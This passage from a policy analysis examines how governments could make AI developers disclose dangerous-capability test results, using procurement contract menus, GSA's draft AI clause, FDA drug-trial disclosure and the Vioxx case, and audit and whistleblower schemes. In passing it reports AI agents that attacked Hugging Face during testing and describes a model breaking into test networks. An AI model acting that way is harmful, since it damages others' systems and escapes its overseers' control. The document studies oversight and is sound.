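Under this menu, the high-cost supplier still makes no effort to save. Laffont and Tirole's more refined menus also include contracts in which the government and the supplier share any overrun. These give high-cost suppliers some reason to economize, but the government then has to leave low-cost suppliers a larger profit to stop them from choosing the same terms. The government also still needs audits, because a supplier whose costs it repays could charge it for other work. Charging costs to the wrong contract was the most common violation in the closed cases GAO examined, with 57 of the 129.

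A government buying an AI model could use the same idea by offering two contracts. The first would pay $100 million but charge the developer $150 million if an official retest found a dangerous capability that the developer did not report. The second would pay $70 million, with joint testing, extra safeguards and no such charge. A developer would expect to earn more from the first contract if it put the chance of the charge below 20%. At 5%, it would expect $92.5 million from the first contract and choose it. At 40%, it would expect only $40 million and choose the second.

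This menu also rewards testing. If the developer at 40% first runs an accurate $5 million test, it can take the $100 million contract after a clean result and the $70 million contract after a bad one. This raises its expected payment, after subtracting the cost of the test, from $70 million to $83 million.

The scheme works only if officials keep the developer's choice of contract confidential. If customers learned that a developer had taken the $70 million contract and treated this as a confession, the disclosure would cost the developer $500 million, so it would not sell to the government.

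### Whether the rules would work on AI developers

A buyer can threaten a supplier only by refusing to buy from it. The penalty calculated earlier, for a $500 million disclosure cost and a 30% chance of detection, was $1.17 billion. Losing federal contracts for three years would cost a developer that much only if it earned about $390 million a year in profit from them. An AI developer may have hundreds of millions of other customers, so it may depend less on the government's business than a shipyard that builds warships.

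Reducing the contract price is an even weaker deterrent. If an agency paid $100 million for a model it would not have bought if it had known the truth, a rule like the pricing-data act's would make a dishonest developer pay $200 million. At a 30% chance of detection, the developer expects to lose $60 million, but it can expect to save $350 million by hiding the finding.

Price cuts do have one advantage over exclusion: the government can use them against a supplier it can't replace. If an agency runs its work on one developer's model, ending the contract would hurt the agency as well as the developer, and both know it. Taking money back doesn't interrupt the agency's work, which is presumably why Congress refused to accept sole-supplier status as a defense. The government can exclude even a leading AI company, as its "very public breakup with Anthropic" early in 2026 showed (the phrase is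 from Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026)), but the threat of exclusion weakens as the number of alternatives falls.

The pricing-data act's distinction between facts and judgments would suit a certified list of dangerous-capability tests. A developer that submitted scores from an older, weaker version of its model would violate the act's requirement that data be current. However, certification covers only facts that exist when the parties agree on a price, so it would not cover a finding made a month later unless the contract required updates.

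The 2008 duty would rarely apply, because it covers crimes and civil fraud, and building a model that can break into networks is neither. It could apply if staff knowingly gave a federal buyer a false score to win a contract. In that case the developer would have to report its own employees.

### What federal buyers now ask of AI developers

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates standing contracts that other agencies can use, published a draft clause for AI purchases, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have been included in all GSA contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) explains that contractors would have had to identify the AI systems they used in performing a contract. According to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion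 of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, they would also have had to report AI-related incidents within 72 hours, preserve the relevant logs, and disclose their bias-testing methods and their systems' known limitations. GSA postponed the clause and published a narrower version for comment in June.

These terms call for some information about testing, but not specifically for the results of dangerous-capability tests. A developer could disclose every known limitation of a model without mentioning that it breaks into seven of ten test networks, because that is a strength rather than a limitation. The June version also requires written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government ends a contract for cause, and it exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties (Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026)). A developer might try to use that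 exemption to withhold details of its tests.

The most useful part of the draft would let the government test a model itself, without relying on the developer's honesty. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the government could run automated assessments at any time, without warning, using its own benchmarks. It would have to reveal the benchmarks only if it cited biased AI as grounds for action against the contractor. A developer can't easily prepare a model for a test it hasn't seen. The provision is aimed at political and other bias, but an agency could use the same right to test for hacking ability and compare the result with the score the developer had certified.

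The June version also addresses the government's dependence on its suppliers. A contractor that loses its contract for breaking the bias rules could have to pay the reasonable cost of removing its system, up to a cap that the contracting officer sets in advance as a percentage of the contract's value. This makes the threat to end a contract more believable. But moving a large agency to another model could easily cost more than the cap, and the agency would have to pay the rest.

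## What drug regulation shows about hidden test results

A government buyer can only refuse to buy a product, but a drug regulator can keep it off the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained this power after a disaster recounted in *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable AI models. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking only its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and amendments in 1962 also required trials of whether it worked.

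### Four stages of disclosure

Drug companies now have to disclose what they learn at four stages, and a different threat backs each duty.

| Stage | What the company discloses | Deadline | What it risks by staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| During trials | Serious, unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused | 15 days, or seven if fatal or life-threatening | The FDA can halt the trial |
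| Application to sell | Results of all trials in patients | Before sale | No licence |
| Public registry | The trial's existence, then its results and harms | 21 days after the first patient joins; results a year after the main data are in | Fines of up to $10,000 a day, loss of federal grants |
| After sale | New serious, unexpected reactions | 15 days | Loss of the licence, patients' lawsuits |

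The first duty comes from a federal rule, 21 CFR 312.32. It also covers animal and laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, so it can apply before anyone has been hurt. The 15-day deadline starts when the company decides that a reaction qualifies for reporting, so a company can gain time by deciding slowly. The seven-day deadline starts when the company first receives the information. The company must also warn the doctors running its trials.

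A company applying for a drug licence won't get one without submitting trial results, so at that stage it gains nothing by leaving the drug untested. It could still submit selected or false results, but FDA statisticians can reanalyze the data on individual patients.

In 2007, Congress required companies to post trial results on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The law covers most late-stage trials of regulated drugs and devices, according to *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting in the United States*, from UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines. Registration makes a company's silence more revealing, because anyone can look up a registered trial and see that its results are missing.

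### What the FDA saw and what doctors read

The best evidence that the licence makes a difference comes from antidepressant trials. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on each trial with the medical journals. They counted a trial as transparently published if the journal article matched the FDA's conclusion about whether the drug had clearly beaten a placebo on the trial's main outcome. A trial did not count if it was unpublished or if the article presented a failure as a success.

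| | Drugs approved 1987–2002 | Drugs approved 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 12 | 4 |
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Trials the FDA judged positive | 38 | 15 |
| Share of the other trials published transparently | 11% | 47% |
| Amount by which journals overstated the average benefit | 0.10 standard deviations | 0.05 standard deviations |

*Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that journals published all but one of the 38 positive trials of the older drugs and all 15 positive trials of the newer ones. The FDA had seven trials of vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, but doctors could read only the two positive ones. Across the four newer drugs, the journals overstated the average benefit by about a fifth.

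Turner and colleagues treat the FDA's files as complete, so their method can't detect a trial that a company also hid from the FDA. But half the trials in those files had failed to show a clear benefit, and a company willing to deceive the FDA is unlikely to have sent it so many failures. The same companies kept many of these results from doctors and faced no penalty for doing so.

Why publication improved is less clear. Medical journals began requiring registration in 2005, and the 2007 law followed, but several of the newer trials had already appeared in journals by 2007. The newer trials were also typically three times as large, which may have made them harder to ignore. Thirty trials of one class of drug are a small sample, and they measured benefits, not harms.

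A regulator can have all the test results and still leave the public uninformed. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers asked the FDA for everything it could release about the trials behind six antidepressants. The material they received didn't include the average improvement in nine trials that had found no significant benefit. The researchers found the missing figures for four of those trials on a drug company's website.

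### Rejection letters and press releases

When the FDA can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a *complete response letter* that lists the reasons. The FDA long treated these letters as confidential, so investors and patients relied on what the company announced. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The releases mentioned 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons, or 14% (Pharmaceutical Online, *An Incomplete Response*). Companies issued no release for 18% of the letters, and 21% of releases matched nothing in the letter (BioCentury, *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters*, 2015).

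Companies disclosed even less when the FDA refused to review an application at all. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* that companies had revealed only 16 of 103 refusal letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them. Most of the reasons were scientific deficiencies.

The difference between the two kinds of letter fits the unraveling argument. Investors often know roughly when the FDA will decide on a drug, so they can infer a rejection if the company says nothing by then. Few people are waiting for news of a refusal to review, so the company can keep it quiet. Investors who know that the FDA rejected a drug still can't tell which reasons the company has left out.

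The FDA began publishing the letters itself in July 2025, with a release of more than 200. In September it posted 89 more and promised to release future letters promptly. Under this policy, the main threat to companies comes from investors. Debevoise & Plimpton's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns companies that shareholders who sue may cite any discrepancy between a company's statements and the FDA's letter. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* believe that companies have become more forthcoming. Researchers could test this impression by repeating the 2015 comparison on the new letters.

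The policy has been unstable. In April 2026 the FDA stopped publishing the letters after a law firm petitioned it on behalf of an unnamed drug company, which wanted more say over what the agency blacked out. Fierce Biotech (2026) reported that the FDA released 14 letters in July, days after confirming the pause. One lawyer, quoted in *Expert* from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, argues that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations. The FDA's commissioner had asked Congress for explicit authority to publish them but has since left. The agency also planned to propose a rule in October, according to RAPS. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the FDA seemed to have stopped again by November 12. Lawmakers who want an AI regulator to publish developers' findings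 should therefore put that power in the statute, because one company's petition was enough to interrupt the FDA's policy, which had no explicit statutory authority.

### Fines that nobody has paid

The public registry has a much weaker record than the licence. On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reports that results are missing for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers. In 2021, an Oxford researcher told RAPS that about 70% of covered trials eventually reported results, but fewer than 40% met the one-year deadline.

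To enforce the duty, the FDA first sends a preliminary notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance, and it can impose a fine if the problem remains 30 days later. As of April 2026, it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. That is about one formal notice for every 375 trials on the March list. The table of the eight cases in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* shows no fines.

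In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). It had already written to Duchesnay about a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents.

Under these rules, a company can miss its deadline without being fined. It will probably never receive a formal notice, and if it does, it has 30 days to post the results. The first company to receive a notice, Acceleron, posted its unfavorable results within a day. UAEM rightly takes such responses as evidence that notices work, but Acceleron's speed also suggests that it could have posted the results much sooner. Even the maximum fine would total only $3.65 million for a year's delay, which a company with a successful drug could easily afford.

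UAEM asked the FDA to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year and to fine those who ignored formal notices, according to the agency's reply (FDA, 2024). The agency refused to increase enforcement because it preferred voluntary compliance to legal action, which takes time and money. MedPath's *FDA Increases Scrutiny on Clinical Trial Data Reporting* suggests that a Supreme Court decision, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, could limit the FDA's power to impose fines through its own proceedings instead of in court.

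Two stronger threats, refusing to approve products and withholding research grants, go largely unused. The FDA told members of Congress in 2023 that a company's failure to post results would not stop the agency from approving the company's products. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, can withhold grants from researchers who don't report, but UAEM found only two cases in which it had done so. A 2022 government audit of the institutes found that more than half of the trials examined had not met the reporting requirements.

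Publicity may have done more than either agency to get trial results reported. In 2019 UAEM published a comparison of 40 leading universities, which together had not reported 31% of the results due. Two years later, Columbia University had raised its reporting rate from 17% to 100%, and Northwestern University from 30% to 100%. UAEM is assessing its own campaign, and a lawsuit over the reporting rules was under way at the time, but the increases are large enough to take seriously.

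The registry's gaps show that a fine achieves little when nobody expects to pay it. They don't prove that fines work worse than licences on the same company, because universities, individual doctors and companies with abandoned drugs run many of the covered trials, and they often have no licence at stake.

Companies also seem to have less incentive to finish testing a drug once they have a licence to sell it. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company studies it further. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that many of these studies are late. Yet a study described in RAPS's *Study* found that companies had completed them for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and had published most of the results. Both findings can be true if companies finish the studies years late, while the drug is on sale.

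### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR, in about 8,000 people with arthritis, to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than an older painkiller, naproxen. The trial did show this, but by March 2000 Merck also knew that more patients had suffered heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen. The journal article published that November was based on 17 heart attacks with Vioxx and four with naproxen, and suggested that naproxen protected the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen prevented heart attacks or Vioxx caused them.

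The article left out three more heart attacks among the Vioxx patients. Its authors later explained that these happened after the trial's cut-off date for heart problems, though the cut-off for stomach problems was about a month later. Merck had told the FDA about the three cases, and the FDA put them on its website in February 2001, where few doctors would have looked.

Merck was less open about two other trials, which tested Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or failing memory. In April 2001 its staff counted 34 deaths among patients assigned to Vioxx and 12 among a similar number assigned to a placebo. The safety report it sent the FDA that July left out patients who had died some time after they stopped taking the pills, and gave the figures as 29 and 17. Merck maintained that it had reported the data properly. The two counts became public in 2008, when the researchers Bruce Psaty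 and Richard Kronmal compared them using company documents from patients' lawsuits.

The FDA acted on the information it had, but slowly. In September 2001 it warned Merck about promotion that played down the heart attacks. At the time it had to negotiate changes to a drug's label with the manufacturer, and the new warning did not appear until April 2002. Vioxx stayed on sale until Merck withdrew it in September 2004. A trial of whether the drug prevented growths in the colon had just shown roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes in patients taking it as in those taking a placebo.

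In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the patients' claims over Vioxx, and in 2011 it agreed to pay another $950 million to settle federal criminal and civil cases over its marketing of the drug. UAEM blames Vioxx for 38,000 American deaths, but this is an estimate, because nobody can tell which heart attacks the drug caused. UAEM's figure of $11 billion for Merck's profits from Vioxx is more likely to be total sales, since sales peaked at about $2.5 billion a year. If so, Merck paid about half of its Vioxx revenue in settlements, years after earning it. The scandal helped to produce the 2007 law, which also let the FDA order label changes.

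The Alzheimer's trials show the risk of relying on a company's summary. Merck sent the FDA a report on the deaths but chose which ones to count. An AI developer could similarly leave out test runs in which testers had helped the model, so a regulator should ask for the record of every run. Patients' lawsuits also uncovered documents that the FDA had not obtained. A safe harbor that protected AI developers from similar lawsuits would remove that source of evidence.

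### Why a drug-style licence would fit AI less well

Merck found the danger while trying to prove a benefit. A drug company needs large trials to get a licence, and a large trial that measures benefits will also record deaths and heart attacks. AI developers usually test for dangerous capabilities separately from the tests that impress customers, so they can neglect the danger tests while running the others thoroughly.

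A drug trial's protocol also states the main outcome, the dose and the number of patients in advance, so an outsider can tell when a company has changed the plan to suit the results. AI tests have no agreed main outcome and can go out of date within a year. A developer could register its own plan, such as 100 attempts on each of ten test networks with a stated set of tools. But it could first run the test in private and then register a version that it knew would give a low score. A drug company would find that much harder, because a secret trial would need patients, doctors, a hospital's consent and a supply of an unapproved drug.

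AI developers also replace their products faster than drug companies do. *Certified Safe* notes that the 1962 amendments gave the FDA 180 days to reject a drug. If a developer replaced its model every six months, a review that long would last as long as the model did. If developers had a year to publish results, as drug companies do, most published results would be about models they no longer sold.

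An AI regulator with a copy of a model would have one advantage over the FDA: it could repeat the developer's test, or run a stronger one, as often as it liked. The FDA can reanalyze a company's data, but it can't give the same patients the drug again.

The most serious difference is that a developer can benefit from a model without releasing it. A drug company earns almost nothing from a drug it can't sell, so refusing a licence takes away nearly all of the drug's value. A developer can use an unreleased model to write software and do research. A model can also do harm before release, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did during testing. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorized internal use first among the challenges for an approval system. It proposes requiring developers to get permission before they start training any model above a computing threshold. The developer would estimate how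 the model's capabilities will progress, the regulator would monitor the training, and the two would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to check each one.

That would give the regulator authority over the model before anyone could use it. But *Certified Safe* concedes that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments to test for them. It also acknowledges that a computing threshold may be a poor way to separate safe models from dangerous ones.

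### Whether future approvals keep companies honest

Supporters of approval systems answer some of these doubts by arguing that a company that keeps developing products must return to the same regulator each time. A regulator that has caught the company lying can demand more proof from then on, so the company risks losing more than the licence for one product.

In the earlier example, with a disclosure cost of $500 million and a 30% chance of detection, a fine had to be about $1.17 billion to deter concealment. Suppose distrust would delay each of a dishonest developer's later models by two months, at $100 million a month. Delays to six models would then cost the developer $1.2 billion, enough to deter concealment without any fine. A developer that releases a model every six months would bear that loss within three years, while a drug company might bring few new products to the FDA in that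 time. Fast releases therefore strengthen the threat of delays, even though they make each review harder.

Vioxx is a reason for caution about this argument. Merck was a large company with many products and strong reason to protect its standing with the FDA, yet it sent the agency the milder count of deaths. Managers who expected to move on before the truth emerged would have given future approvals little weight. A start-up with a single model has no later approvals to lose. The argument also doesn't apply to a developer that expects its current model to put it permanently ahead of its rivals, since it would accept a few later delays to release that model early.

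## Combining the measures and checking whether they work

Documents from patients' lawsuits exposed what the drug regulator had missed about Vioxx, so two imperfect checks caught more than either would have alone. Audits and insider reports about AI models also catch more together. But some measures weaken each other when a regulator combines them carelessly.

### How much a combination saves

If audits alone detect 30% of hidden findings and disclosure costs a developer $500 million, the fine needed to deter concealment is about $1.17 billion. If 30 employees also have a combined 45% chance of revealing the finding, independently of the audits, it stays hidden only when both fail, which happens 38.5% of the time (70% of 55%). Detection then rises to about 62%, and the necessary fine falls to about $313 million.

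| Situation | Detection probability | Smallest effective fine if D is $500 million | If D is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 30% | $1.17 billion | $2.33 billion |
| Audits and independent insiders | 62% | $313 million | $626 million |
| Same, but only five people know | 37% | $861 million | $1.72 billion |
| Auditors catch only what insiders would reveal anyway | 45% | $611 million | $1.22 billion |

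Doubling D always doubles the fine needed to deter hiding. Correlation between audits and insider reports has a subtler effect, and it is likely because a company that keeps poor logs probably also has frightened staff. Suppose half of all developers are open, so that audits detect 50% of their hidden findings and insiders reveal 75%. For the other, secretive half, the figures are 10% and 15%. The averages are still 30% and 45%, but the combined detection probability is 88% at an open developer and 24% at a secretive one. A secretive developer will hide its finding unless the fine is about $1.63 billion. A regulator that set the fine from the averages would deter only the open developers, which need less deterrence.

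Confidential reporting helps with both kinds of developer. In the earlier breakdown, lost customers made up $200 million of D. If confidentiality prevents that whole loss, reporting costs $300 million. Hiding costs about $308 million on average, because it carries a 62% chance of losing the full $500 million. The average developer would then report even without a fine, but a secretive one would still need a fine of about $780 million.

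### One finding from test to response

Suppose Elm, the imaginary developer with the riskiest model, faces an $800 million penalty for concealing a finding and no penalty for reporting one.

1. **Before the test.** Elm registers a plan of 100 attempts on each of ten test networks, using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. It can't sell the model or use it widely in-house until it has run the test. Its logs go automatically to a store that neither its staff nor its models can alter.
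2. **March 1.** The model breaks into seven networks. The rules set the reporting level at three, so the duty starts that day, whatever Elm's managers think the result means.
3. **March 6.** Elm's first report is due at a confidential government office. It gives the score, the tools and any help the testers provided, and an executive certifies the list of tests.
4. **March 20.** Independent testers repeat the test on the same version. The office warns the hospitals whose software the model can exploit.
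5. **April.** Elm and the regulator agree on safeguards, and the model stays off the internet until the testers have checked them.
6. **June 1.** Elm releases the model, two months late, with a public summary that names the capability but not the method.

If Elm says nothing on March 6, it could lose $1.3 billion if it is caught. With a 62% chance of detection, its expected loss is about $800 million, compared with $300 million for reporting. Even at a secretive company, where the chance of detection is 24%, hiding would cost slightly more on average than reporting.

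No American state has all of these rules, but California may come closer. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, sets out recommendations published on November 18 that would require independent testing during training, development and deployment, widen incident reporting, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The legislature would still have to turn them into law. The office that receives the reports also needs a way to rank them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

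### Where the measures undo one another

Leniency that stays open too long can cancel the effect of insider reports. Suppose Elm could hide its finding, wait to see whether an employee reported it to the government, and then confess without a fine. After an insider report, Elm would still lose the $500 million that disclosure costs, but only an audit could lead to a fine. If insiders always report before the auditors arrive, the fine needed without confidentiality rises from $313 million back to $1.17 billion, the same as with no insider reports.

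Existing policies draw this line in different places. The US Justice Department's 2026 policy on corporate crime is more forgiving than the EPA's, which excludes violations that a regulator would probably have discovered anyway. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *DOJ releases first ever department wide corporate enforcement policy* that a company can still qualify after an internal whistleblower report if it tells the department as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 120 days. According to the National Law Review, that limit applies even if the company hasn't finished its own investigation. Elm has only five days, counted from the test result. If an employee speaks on day two, Elm can still qualify for leniency by reporting on time, but an employee speaking on day six doesn't extend the deadline.

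Rewards can also set employees against their employer. Federal News Network's *Impact of the new DOJ whistleblower pilot program for individuals* (2024) argues that the Justice Department's rewards discourage staff from reporting internally, because the employee and the company both try to reach the government first. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for whistleblowers, concluded from its own data that reward programs had no negative effect on internal reporting, but both sources have an obvious interest in the answer.

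A scheme can avoid most of this race by paying insiders only for facts that the developer has failed to report by its deadline. This creates a smaller problem, because an engineer who alone noticed the result could keep quiet until March 7 and then claim the money. The scheme should therefore pay only employees who had warned a manager or can show that managers already knew.

Auditing every company that files a report leaves fewer audits for finding what other companies hide. Suppose officials can carry out ten full audits a year, and these detect 30% of hidden findings if all ten go to developers that reported nothing. If eight go to developers that filed reports instead, detection by audit falls to about 6%. Even if insiders may also expose hidden findings, the fine needed to deter hiding them then rises from $313 million to about $535 million. Officials can instead retest only the reported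 capability, which is cheaper than a full audit, and choose the targets of full audits by lottery.

The most damaging mismatch is a strong duty to report with no duty to test. With audits alone and no fine, the thorough test in the earlier example is worth $5 million on average to a developer that plans to hide a bad result. Enforcing disclosure turns that gain into the $65 million loss calculated earlier, so the developer stops testing. Confidential reporting cuts the loss to $25 million, so to get the developer to test, holding back an untested model must cost it more than $25 million. If the developer thinks a bad result is as likely as a good one, holding back the model must cost it more than $130 million.

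### Signs that a scheme is working

Anyone judging a scheme can start with five measures, though each can mislead.

| Measure | Encouraging result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of findings that outsiders reveal first | Low | Perhaps no outsider is looking |
| Time from test result to first report | A few days | A company that chooses its own date of "discovery" can shorten it |
| Seriousness of what developers report | Some reports that cost the developer money | Serious findings may be rare |
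| Surprise retests | Scores close to the developer's | Both sides may test weakly |
| Penalties collected | Some, where retests expose concealment | Zero fits both perfect honesty and no enforcement |

An outsider can also reveal something that the developer didn't know. Hochberg (2026) notes in *Fixed or just hidden?* that OpenAI recognized the Hugging Face intruders as its own agents only after Hugging Face announced the attack. That was a failure of monitoring rather than honesty, so officials should check the logs before they count such a case as concealment.

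The seriousness of the violations reported matters because companies that report their own violations under the EPA's policy mostly report paperwork failures. Penalties matter because they affect later reports. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) observes that disclosures about cryptocurrency and cybersecurity improved after prosecutions.

A count of reports is as ambiguous for AI developers as it was for defense contractors, and weak testing adds another possible explanation for a low count. Suppose developers report dangerous capabilities in five of 100 models. There may be ten dangerous models, with tests catching five and developers reporting all five. There may be 20, with weaker tests catching five and developers again reporting all five. Or there may be 20, with tests catching ten and developers hiding five of those. Developers report honestly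 only in the first two cases, and in the second, the tests miss 15 dangerous models.

Random retests can separate these cases. If testers examine a random sample of models and find eight dangerous capabilities, six of which the developers had already reported, the reporting rate is about 75%. If developers filed 30 reports in total, there were probably about 40 dangerous capabilities to report. With only eight capabilities in the sample, though, the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 97%. The testers also need to check the developers' logs to see whether the two unreported capabilities were hidden or never found.

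### What companies tell their investors

A second way to judge reporting is to compare it with a list of events that somebody else compiled. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) did this for American securities filings. They took 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports, and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

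| Strongest mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a resulting lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. It matched both the technology and the harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the rest.

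The main result looks solid, because Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed and found no disclosures they had missed. The second row is less certain, because another coder disagreed about all three cases. Depending on how those cases are classified, between five and seven incidents received some specific disclosure.

But the study doesn't show that companies concealed 300 incidents. The press had already reported them, and securities law requires companies to disclose only what would matter to a reasonable investor. A company may also have discussed an incident on its website or in a call with analysts, which the study didn't cover. The study also leaves out 243 incidents at private companies, and it can't include failures that never became public, which a disclosure scheme most needs to uncover.

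The filings do show when companies disclose bad news. Two of the four incidents came with large costs: about $304 million at Zillow, whose algorithm had been buying houses, and $478 million at General Motors, over its Cruise driverless cars. A dangerous capability that hasn't harmed anyone doesn't appear in a company's accounts, so the duty to inform investors is unlikely to make a developer disclose it.

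*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applied a looser test to 1,901 incidents, checking whether the company's filings mentioned the same type of risk at all. For half of the incidents, the filings never did. That share fell from 68% for incidents in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, so general warnings became much more common. Yet the companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. A regulator would have seen rapid progress by counting mentions of AI risk, but very little by counting reported incidents. The data also leave out private developers, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

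### A pilot that could measure effects

Disclosure can reduce harm as well as reveal it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. AI catastrophes, unlike mine injuries, are too rare to count, so a pilot would have to measure how honestly developers report instead.

Officials could introduce the scheme in stages, randomly assigning nine developers to three groups that start six months apart, and compare developers already in the scheme with those still waiting. They would need baseline retests before the first group started. With only three developers in each group, however, one unusual developer could determine the result, and those still waiting might improve their reporting before they join.

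The staggered dates of the state laws are less useful for comparison, because the same large developers must obey all of them. California's new audit law creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, with the approval criteria due by May 2027 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). It won't provide a clean comparison either, because developers with little to hide are more likely to volunteer. If more developers apply than the auditors can handle, the state could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners with the losers.

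Randomized audits would probably reveal more, because each developer can supply many cases. For each model, a lottery could choose either the hacking tests or the biology tests to have a 60% chance of an audit that can lead to a fine. The other set would have a 20% chance. The developer would learn the odds before it reported. Independent testers would later retest every model in both subjects, which could lead to new safeguards but not to fines. If developers reported a larger share of their findings where the odds were 60%, the higher chance of an audit would be the likely reason. Comparing subjects within the same company also keeps most differences between open and secretive developers from affecting the result.

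The pilot is still limited by the number of findings. Distinguishing a reporting rate of 50% from one of 80% takes about 40 findings in each group. If nine developers release four models a year each, and one in five models has a dangerous capability in a given subject, the pilot would yield about seven findings a year in each group and take almost six years. Officials could get an earlier answer by also checking ordinary test results. If each model has 20 logged tests, there would be 720 results a year, and auditors could check whether a random sample of them appears accurately in the developers' reports. Results from one company tend to resemble each other, so these would provide less information than 720 independent results, and developers who report minor results honestly may not do the same with alarming ones.

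*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a similar lottery for research papers, in which journals and funders would check a random sample and publish the overall results. An AI regulator could publish the reporting rate at each audit probability without naming any developer. It should also commit to its measures and end date before the first audit, so that neither officials nor developers can pick favorable figures afterwards.
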